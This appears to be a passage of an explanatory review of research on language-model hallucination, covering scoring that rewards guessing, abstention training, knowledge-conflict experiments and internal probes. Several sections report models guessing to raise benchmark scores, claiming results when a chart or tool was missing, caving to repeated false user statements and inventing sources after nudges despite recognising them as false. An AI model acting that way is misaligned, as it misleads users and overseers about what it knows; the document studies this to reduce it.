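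N counts mentions, not people. If the 1,000 were people, and the other 800 had ten mentions each, N would be 8,200 and the singleton rate only 2.4%. Training examples with "I don't know" as the answer also lower the rate, because they count towards N but never towards S.

Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of this bound in 2024, without prompts or the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of their theorem gives no useful bound once the training corpus is large enough. It replaces corpus size in the bound with the model's *innovation rate*, the probability that the model produces something outside its training text. A model with a positive innovation rate must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large the corpus, as long as true statements are rare among those not in the training text.

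In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and errors. They also discuss a case that fits less well. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, in publication lists, announcements and other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. They suggest that neural networks are worse than a database at storing titles. That may be right, but then a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate.

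### Marking that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues also argue that this only partly works because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing has the higher average score whenever there is any chance of being right. Hedged answers such as "probably in autumn" get no credit either. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use right/wrong marking and give no credit for abstaining.

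On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy places o4-mini above it.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model so in the question. If t is the confidence that the examiner requires, a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability q expects

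q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A guess at 30% confidence now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so abstaining is better, while an answer at 80% confidence still earns 0.2.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and machine learning. Stating the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an *open rubric*, is newer. Without it, examiners would have to agree on how bad errors are in general, and nothing in the question would indicate whether a model should guess.

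The *Nature* version tests whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The tests used four leading models of late 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
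|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when one point was deducted for each error. It would also have raised scores under an unannounced penalty (GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28). Announcing the penalty changed the models' own behaviour, since all four scored higher without the safeguard when the penalty was announced than when it wasn't. They still guessed far too much. With announced penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

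Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps under an open rubric with no penalty, but the safeguard used there is a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The case study shows that changing how answers are marked can reverse the ranking of two versions of a model. Developers would plausibly respond by training different models, but the study doesn't test this. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

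### Training models to abstain

Training can also penalize wrong answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable r for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

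With r = −0.5, the threshold is 25%, which random guessing among four options reaches, and neither model abstained. With r = 0.3, the threshold is 65%. The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, then abstained on every question, and Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41%. Compared with the untrained model given the same option to abstain, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%. It therefore lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 71% to 82%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

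On open-ended mathematics problems, the same reward did not teach Granite to abstain. The model had almost never answered "I don't know" before, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues therefore trained it on examples of abstention before applying the reward. Its errors then fell from 54% to 26%, and its correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

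Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, ran into a related difficulty with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Their reward depended on a confidence threshold in the prompt, and the training algorithm compared the rewards of responses sampled for the same question. If every response attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so it has no effect on the comparison. Terven and colleagues tried four variants of the training on trivia questions. All four made the model much more cautious, and its average score rose from −0.14 to around zero, which is also the score of a model that never answers. None of the planned comparisons between the variants showed a reliable difference.

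Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate *selector* to choose which of its answers to show worked better. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector showed more answers to the trivia questions (31% instead of 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23%). On a second set of questions, for which the selector had not been tuned, automatic marking rated 43% of the answers it showed as wrong, and it scored slightly below never answering. A human check of 150 responses found 40 right answers that the automatic marking had rejected, but correcting these did not change either conclusion.

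A single model that obeyed whatever confidence threshold a user stated would be more convenient. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one, and reports that an earlier attempt failed when it varied the threshold during training. Other researchers have argued that one model lacks the capacity to suit every attitude to risk.

### Whether errors are inevitable

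Some researchers argue from the theory of computation that no training could remove hallucination. Xu and colleagues made this case in 2024, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present a version of it. Their main proof is a diagonal argument of the kind that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. Language models are computer programs, so one can list them all as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. One can also list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
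2. Define a "truth" f by letting the correct answer to each input sᵢ be something other than what hᵢ outputs for it.
3. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input.

The proof is valid, but f is an artificial function built to contradict the models, so the result implies nothing about birthdays or court cases. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof doesn't establish this. It chooses which model to contradict using the formula k mod (k+1), which always equals k, so each model is chosen only once. Using a list that returns to every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

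Another of their theorems concerns the real problem of predicting whether a given computer program will ever stop. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, one could put the corrections in a table, and the model and the table together would solve the problem for all programs. Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

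This theorem allows the model only two outputs, "stops" and "does not stop". The diagonal argument likewise counts "I don't know" as wrong unless it is the correct answer. If abstaining isn't an error, neither theorem implies that a model must err. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers everything else with "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about their paper, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

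But hardly anyone would want to use such a program, because people want models to write sentences that nobody has written before. Several theorems show that this involves a trade-off. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The relation between innovation and error in *Innovation* supports a similar conclusion.

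Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an abstract game in which an algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. If the candidate languages can be listed one after another, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors, and the best breadth it can achieve (roughly, the share of the language it covers) is one half. For larger collections, the errors may have to continue forever, at a rate that depends on the collection.

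A trade-off between making few errors and answering many questions therefore seems unavoidable. The theorems don't establish how steep this trade-off is for the questions people actually ask. Terven and colleagues' selector provides one data point. It withheld 69% of the answers to trivia questions, and one in seven of the answers it showed was still wrong.

### Contradictions of a source in the context

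In all the birthday examples the model lacks a fact, whereas when a summary of the TechCorp article reports that the company exceeded expectations, the relevant fact is in the prompt. The general inequality still applies, because Kalai and colleagues also prove it for models that respond to a prompt c, which can include a document. V and E then become V_c and E_c, the valid and wrong responses to each prompt, and the correction term becomes max|V_c|/min|E_c|. A long article has many valid summaries, but this term is probably still small, since each summary can be made wrong in many ways.

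The theorem implies that a calibrated model will write false summaries if its probabilities don't separate them from true ones. But it gives no reason why the probabilities would fail to do so, given that the article determines which summaries are true.

The singleton bound applies to a base model's false answers about patternless facts that its training text never mentioned. It assumes that the correct answer is random and that nothing in the prompt reveals it, so it doesn't apply when a model contradicts a document that contains the answer. It also does little to explain unsupported additions. When a model adds someone's nationality to a summary unasked, the bound can help predict how often the nationality will be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model added it.

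Kalai and colleagues attribute contradictions of the prompt to *poor models*, meaning models that cannot represent the task well or have not fitted it well. Their example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so the error was avoidable.

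"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a small result about trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Take the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should end in "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must give each ending the same probability in both sentences, and on average it is wrong at least half the time. The context included the "She" or "He" that would have prevented the error, but the model could not use it. Current models can read far more than two words back, so if they contradict a document, the cause must be something else, which the theorem doesn't identify.

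Abstaining when repeated answers disagree helps less here because, as Hajji and colleagues reported, that check generally misses departures from the input. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that blocked answers mainly when they varied between attempts or had little overlap with the supplied text. Given two sources that contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to pick one and repeat it, and the filter did not block the answer on seven of ten such items. This was a very small test of an old model, and the error was ignoring a conflict between sources, but the filter relied partly on the same kind of consistency check as the safeguard in the *Nature* study.

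The incentive to guess applies when a document doesn't contain the answer. If a user asks for the delivery date in a contract that doesn't give one, the model should say so. Training that rewarded any attempt at an answer encourages the model to supply a date anyway, adding a claim the contract doesn't support. If the contract does give the date, guessing has no advantage over reading it, so a wrong date must have some other cause.

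## Experiments that alter, remove or contradict the source

Experiments can help explain why a model contradicts a document that contains the answer, which the theorems about guessing do not explain. Suppose a document gives a company's headquarters as Lyon, but a model given the document answers Paris. This answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the document or ignored it in favour of something it learned in training. Researchers can find out more by changing the document and asking again. If the document now gives Marseille and the model still answers Paris, the document had little effect on the answer.

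*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on code-generating models, describes the procedure in general terms. A prompt consists of a context c and a question q, and the model's answer to q alone is its parametric answer. The experimenter writes a new context c′ that contradicts this answer, then gives the model c′ and q together. The response is *parametric* if it repeats the original answer, *conflicting* if it follows c′, and *other* if it does neither. Only the context has changed, so any systematic difference in the answers is an effect of the context.

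### Replacing Germany with Taiwan

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) built such tests automatically, using a method called *entity substitution*. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the accompanying passage reports the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917.

1. Software identifies "Germany" as the answer and as the name of a place.
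2. It replaces every "Germany" in the passage with another place name, in this case "Taiwan".
3. The model receives the same question with the altered passage.
4. "Taiwan" counts as following the passage, "Germany" as answering from memory, and anything else as "other".

The model answered "Germany". That is true but unfaithful, like answering "Paris" after reading a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars.

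Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. They summarised the results as a *memorisation ratio*:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of altered passages on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer on 20 of 100 altered passages, the substitute on 50 and something else on 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although they are errors too. In the actual experiments, a large portion of the answers matched neither the passage nor the original answer.

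The main model was T5, an early text generator. After training on general-knowledge questions, it rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original answer on up to 20% of the altered passages. After training on questions about news stories, it gave the original answer on up to 75%. The ratio also rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion weights. But when Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, answers from memory fell to negligible levels, so the reliance on memory depended on what the training rewarded.

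Ming and colleagues ran similar tests on larger models with FaithEval, a benchmark they published in 2024. It has 4,992 pairs of question and context, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it. Some contexts leave out the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". Others contain documents that disagree, and the model should report the conflict. A third group contains a false statement, and the model should answer according to the context. According to Bang and colleagues, models had particular trouble with the false contexts, where they often answered from common knowledge instead.

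### Why the published rates disagree

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile results that seem to contradict each other. It reports that the models tested by Longpre and colleagues relied on memory 47% of the time. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The two groups used very different passages. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing text, while Xie and colleagues had a language model write a fluent text supporting the false answer.

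*Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) reports a suspicion that models rely less on swapped passages because the passages are incoherent. Most human readers would also doubt a passage saying that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Human raters judged the name grammatical in 84% of the altered passages and 98% of the originals, but they did not assess whether the passages were believable. The experiments also used different models several years apart, so text quality may not explain the whole gap.

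The number of passages matters as well. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), researchers retrieved many passages for each question and replaced the answer in all of them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that memorisation in that study was below 3.6% with 50 to 100 passages. The agreement among the passages probably helped keep it that low. When Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both the memorised answer and a rival one, models tended to give the memorised answer.

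Entity substitution tests whether an answer depends on the passage when the passage and the model's memory disagree. With ordinary documents, there is often no such disagreement. TechCorp's quarterly results would be new to any model, so a summary claiming that the company exceeded expectations cannot be the result of memory overriding the source. The same is true of a private contract. The experiments also tend to use questions with a single name or number as the answer, which are easy to mark but unlike a request to summarise ten pages.

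Most of these experiments also test the less useful case. As *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* notes, researchers have mostly studied conflicts in which the model's memory is correct and the passage is wrong. People who look something up usually worry about the opposite, that the model's memory is out of date. Some evidence suggests that this case is harder. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a published keynote lecture, reports on tests with facts that change over time or are disputed. Being a fact of this kind was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a contradicting context would fail to change the model's answer, ahead of the fact's popularity. If that holds for current products, retrieval may work least well for questions about changing or disputed facts, where people need it most.

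### False capitals in 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They combined 218 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 47,299 prompts. The models ranged from the very old GPT-2 to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. The largest had 32 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the much larger systems behind commercial chatbots.

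On average, the models gave the remembered capital in 30% of cases. The rate was 58% when the false statement concerned a country's official language and 7% when it concerned a company's headquarters. A low rate can mean that a model has no remembered answer to give, rather than that it follows the context. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked who wrote certain books, without including a false statement, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models got none right. For capitals and official languages, all models above a modest size answered at least 85% of such questions correctly, so they had remembered answers that could compete with the context.

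Larger models answered from memory more often, as in 2021 (the rank correlation between model size and the rate of remembered capitals was 0.48). The later stages of training had no consistent effect. On the capitals, they lowered the rate of remembered answers by 10 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 14 in the "Reasoning" versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41 points in the "Instruct" versions. Knowing that a model has been trained to follow instructions is therefore not enough to predict whether it will answer from the document.

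The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question with unfinished sentences such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". With the false statement held fixed, the choice of wording changed Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by up to 95 points. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 80.) This is a strong reason to distrust any single figure for how often a model follows its context, including the averages above.

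### Longer passages and distracting text

Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same falsehood. All 31 models then followed the context more often, with a median increase of 19 points and a range of 1 to 57. This comparison uses the same models throughout, so it is better evidence for the effect of fluent text than the contrast between Longpre's and Xie's results.

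The effect could still come from length rather than content. To separate the two, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the short false statement and put a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this irrelevant text raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29% to 93%, which is hard to explain as persuasion. But in the smallest Pythia models, more filler made the false statement less influential. The other model families showed no common pattern. With the filler, one Ministral-3 model followed the context 23 percentage points more often and another 39 points less often.

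Text on the same topic was a more reliable distraction. In the Pythia models, a list of true statements about other countries' capitals reduced the share of answers that followed the false statement, and longer lists reduced it further. An encyclopaedia description of the country, with the capital removed, had a similar effect. Search engines return this kind of text, which is related to the question but does not always contain the answer.

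Moving the false statement relative to the filler could also change a model's results by tens of points. The longest filler was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. These experiments show that length and position can matter in a short prompt, but they don't provide a rate for a 100-page report or establish that the middle of such a report is the riskiest place for an important fact.

### Questions about images that are not there

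Researchers can also remove the source and leave the question unchanged. OpenAI did this with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, by deleting all the charts. A model should then reply that it has received no image. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) give the share of responses that failed this test. They also give results for questions that required web browsing when the browsing tool didn't work.

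| Model | Chart removed | Browsing tool broken |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% (strict format), 34.1% (lenient format) | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% (strict format), 54% (lenient format) | 9.1% |

The fall from 87% to 9% followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks it could not do, some with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The training evidently worked when charts were missing, but it carried over less well to other unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions with missing details or false premises, GPT-5 Thinking declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

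GPT-5.2 then did about as badly as o3. OpenAI found that prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", were part of the cause. A model that obeys such an instruction cannot mention that the chart is missing. GPT-5.1 failed equally often with strict and lenient formats, which suggests that the difference lies in how GPT-5.2 weighs the instruction, not in strict-format questions being harder. GPT-5.2 also failed more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient, so strict output requirements explain only part of the change.

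The CharXiv result suggests that a user who asks for one number from an attachment that failed to upload may get a number anyway. Asking for a short answer removes the sentence in which the model could have reported the problem. The result concerns a rigid format, though, and does not show that concise answers are less accurate when the source is present.

OpenAI has changed these tests over time, so the trend is hard to follow. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deceptive behaviour on prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, while the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the search tool is unavailable and the model should say so in its final message. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour,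 so users of those products may see fewer failures.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's results, describes two sets of 500 prompts that the company uses to test for similar errors. Prompts in one set refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Prompts in the other ask for work that requires tools the model doesn't have, such as running code or reading a file. Claude Mythos Preview avoided false claims on 84.8% of the tool prompts.

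Models can also answer correctly without the source. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on an experiment in which models answered questions from image benchmarks without the images. On medical benchmarks, they reached up to 99% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outperformed both the leading models and radiologists. A high score on questions about a source is therefore weak evidence that a model used the source, unless researchers have also tested the model without it.

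### Fifty repetitions of a false statement

In the experiments with capitals, a single false sentence was often enough to change the answer. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested what happens when a user keeps repeating a false statement. Their study, which *Scientific Reports* published in 2026, repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", up to 50 times within a conversation. According to the newspaper Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but had accepted 18 of those by the end. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it rejected the statement, accepted it and then rejected it again.

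Under repetition, the share of responses that affirmed a falsehood ranged from 12.3% for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every statement had all 50 repetitions, 0.08% would be 4 responses out of 5,000. *Study*, Kelley's news release for the university, lists the other five models as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all seven with newer models, so the percentages describe older systems. The spread is more informative, because models available at the same time differed by a factor of about 150.

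All seven models were more likely to give way on obscure topics, which fits the finding that models give way less often on facts they have learned well. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek corrected all of their own false responses when shown them in a new conversation. They apparently still had the right information, but the earlier conversation had led them to answer falsely.

A user's suggestion can also lead a model to invent a source. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a news release from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes models that made up references to Hitler in films after a nudge from the user. The models mixed accurate history with scenes that do not exist, which made the answers more believable. The researchers add that a model can internally recognise a claim as false and still go along with it.

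The Arizona team counted it as a failure when a model accepted what its context stated, but the same behaviour is a success on FaithEval. A model that always followed its context would get full marks on FaithEval's false passages but would also agree that squares have five sides, while one that always relied on its memory would reject the five-sided square and fail on those passages. The rule about which information prevails, which Liu and colleagues call the conflict policy, has to come from the task.

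Many prompts don't make clear whether a model should rely on the context or on its own knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data has Argentina as football's world champions, and a user who mentions that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. The model should accept this, although a false statement would look the same. Checking plausibility can help a model reject a claim that squares have five sides, but not a believable error. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 89.2% of questions that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the context contained highly plausible conflicting text. Training a model to resist such text could also make it less likely to accept the result of a match played after its training ended.

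## Measurements inside the network when an output departs from its source

Rewriting a document can show how much it affects an answer, but not what happens inside the model. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record the numbers the network computes as it produces each word. They can look for numbers that differ between faithful and unfaithful answers, which gives a correlation. They can also intervene by changing some of these numbers while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes, which gives better evidence of a cause.

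### From the document to the next word

A language model is a stack of layers, about 30 in a small model. At each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it through two kinds of component. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, so a document can affect the answer only through them. *Feed-forward layers* work on one position at a time and hold much of the model's parametric knowledge.

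After the last layer, a language model converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion after an earlier layer to estimate what the model would output if it stopped there. This technique is called the *logit lens*.

Suppose again that a document gives a company's headquarters as Lyon and the model's training text associated the company with Paris. When a user asks for the headquarters, the answer might develop like this (the percentages are invented):

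1. In the middle layers, some attention heads copy "Lyon" from the document to the position where the answer will start. The logit lens gives Lyon 60% and Paris 30%.
2. A feed-forward layer near the end reacts to the company's name and adds numbers that favour Paris. Lyon now has 30% and Paris 60%.
3. No later layer reverses this, and the model writes "Paris".

The error could also start earlier. The heads might give "Lyon" little weight, or later layers might lose what the heads had copied.

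### Scores for use of the document and for memory

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both influences in Llama2-7B-chat, a model with 7 billion weights, using the annotated responses in RAGTruth.

Their *external context score* measures how closely a response matches the parts of the document that a head attends to. For each response token, they take the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight and average their final-layer representations into a vector e. The score is the cosine similarity between e and the response token's own representation x, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction:

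E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The *parametric knowledge score* compares the logit-lens probabilities just before a feed-forward layer with those just after it:

P = JSD(q_before ‖ q_after)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), measured in bits, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. It would be about 0.07 for step 2 of the Lyon example.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores in hallucinated responses. The heads most closely associated with errors tended to be *copying heads*, which reproduce earlier tokens. Further analysis suggested that these heads usually attended to the right text, and that the model more often lost the information afterwards.

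Both scores are indirect, and Sun and colleagues call them intuitive proxies. The second score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction, and it is an assumption that this change reflects added memory. A layer that moved the model from Paris back to Lyon would also score 0.07. The context score measures similarity of meaning, so "exceeded expectations" might score well against "missed expectations".

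Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the feed-forward layers associated with errors. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to other components did. This is evidence that a faithful answer depends on these components, but not that they caused the particular errors in RAGTruth. In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers, and they report that this made LLaMA models more truthful. They also report that a detector based on the two scores significantly outperformed existing ones on RAGTruth and a second dataset.

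Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed the same scores in Qwen3-0.6b, a model less than a tenth the size, using questions about the financial reports of large American companies. After automatic judges labelled the responses, 1,852 remained for training a classifier on the scores. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that were hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two.

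| Detector | Responses by Qwen3-0.6b: precision / recall / F1 | Responses by GPT-4.1 mini: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the internal scores | 64% / 90% / 75% | 63% / 94% / 75% |
| GPT-5, asked to judge | 77% / 93% / 84% | 92% / 66% / 77% |
| Qwen3-0.6b, asked to judge | 70% / 20% / 32% | 79% / 31% / 45% |

The classifier performs far better than prompting the small model for a judgment, but more than a third of the outputs it flags are false positives. Other models produced the labels, so some outputs labeled as errors may not be errors.

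GPT-4.1 mini's weights are not public, so Tan and colleagues gave its responses, with the documents, to Qwen3-0.6b and computed the scores in that model. The classifier worked about as well as before, which makes this an inexpensive way to check a commercial model. But the result also weakens the claim that the scores reveal why an answer went wrong, because Qwen3-0.6b did not write these answers. The scores must partly reflect how well a text matches a document, regardless of which model wrote the text. Tan and colleagues also found no link between the context scores and copying heads in Qwen3-0.6b, so that part of the earlier account may be specific to Llama models.

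### Tables and graphs flattened into text

A model can read a database only after software has turned it into text, for example by writing a film's release year as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B 5,000 questions about films, each with a list of such facts that always included the ones needed for the answer.

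One of Li and colleagues' scores, *structural shortcut reliance*, is the share of attention on the facts that directly connect the question to the answer, minus the share on everything else. The other, the *semantic alignment score*, is the similarity between the model's late-layer representation of each answer token and the closest supporting fact. Each score alone correlated only weakly with whether the answer was right (−0.05 and 0.15). They then split the answers at the median of each score and compared the error rates of the four resulting groups. They repeated this for film questions that need two facts and for questions about tables.

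| Attention and alignment | One-fact questions | Two-fact questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attention, high alignment | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Focused attention, high alignment | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Broad attention, low alignment | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| Focused attention, low alignment | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

The group with broad attention and high alignment had the lowest error rate each time. On tables, though, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time in every group, so the scores hardly separate good answers from bad ones.

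A detector trained on both scores for one-fact questions reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. But the procedure uses the correct answer to identify the directly connecting facts, and a user checking an answer doesn't have the correct one.

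Li and colleagues attribute low alignment to the feed-forward layers. But they measure a representation from near the end of the network, which also contains everything the attention heads have added. They altered nothing inside the model and describe the study as observational.

### Attention patterns of the two types of error

None of these scores distinguishes a contradiction of the document from an error due to missing knowledge. Hajji and colleagues compared detectors on each type of error separately, in six open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion weights. Their "extrinsic" errors were wrong answers to questions about Wikipedia and invented details about things that do not exist. Their "intrinsic" errors were wrong answers to questions about passages that lacked the answer, contradicted themselves or contradicted well-known facts.

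Their detector gives each token of an answer a confidence c, which depends on the token's probability p, the previous token's confidence and an attention weight a:

c_t = α · p_t + (1 − α) · a_t · c_(t−1)

In the original version of this method, a is the attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average attention to all input tokens, reasoning that a model that gives the document little attention is probably answering from memory.

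The attention-based versions did best on intrinsic errors, which comparing repeated answers generally misses, but not on extrinsic ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on self-contradictory passages, comparing repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while attention to the input reached 0.72. The original version, which uses only the preceding token, already reached 0.71, so attention to the document in particular adds very little here.

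In measurements inside the network, one of the six models, Mistral-7B, was noticeably less certain about passages that lacked the answer than about passages that contained it. It still tended to answer incorrectly when it should have declined.

### Recognising a name

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal signal of which facts it can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for one in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

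They then used *sparse autoencoders*, which break the residual stream down into many separate directions, only a few of them active at any time. Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the most general "known" direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the most general "unknown" one to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same directions worked for all four kinds of name, and those in the middle layers separated known from unknown best.

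To test whether a direction d affects behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added it to the residual stream x while the model answered:

x_new = x + α · d

Researchers asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. With the "unknown" direction added, the model refused to answer nearly all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up athlete it had previously declined to discuss. The researchers used random directions as a control.

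This intervention shows that the directions can control refusals. But the push was about twice the size of the residual stream, so the result doesn't show how much the directions matter in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" direction reduces attention from the heads that normally retrieve facts about a name.

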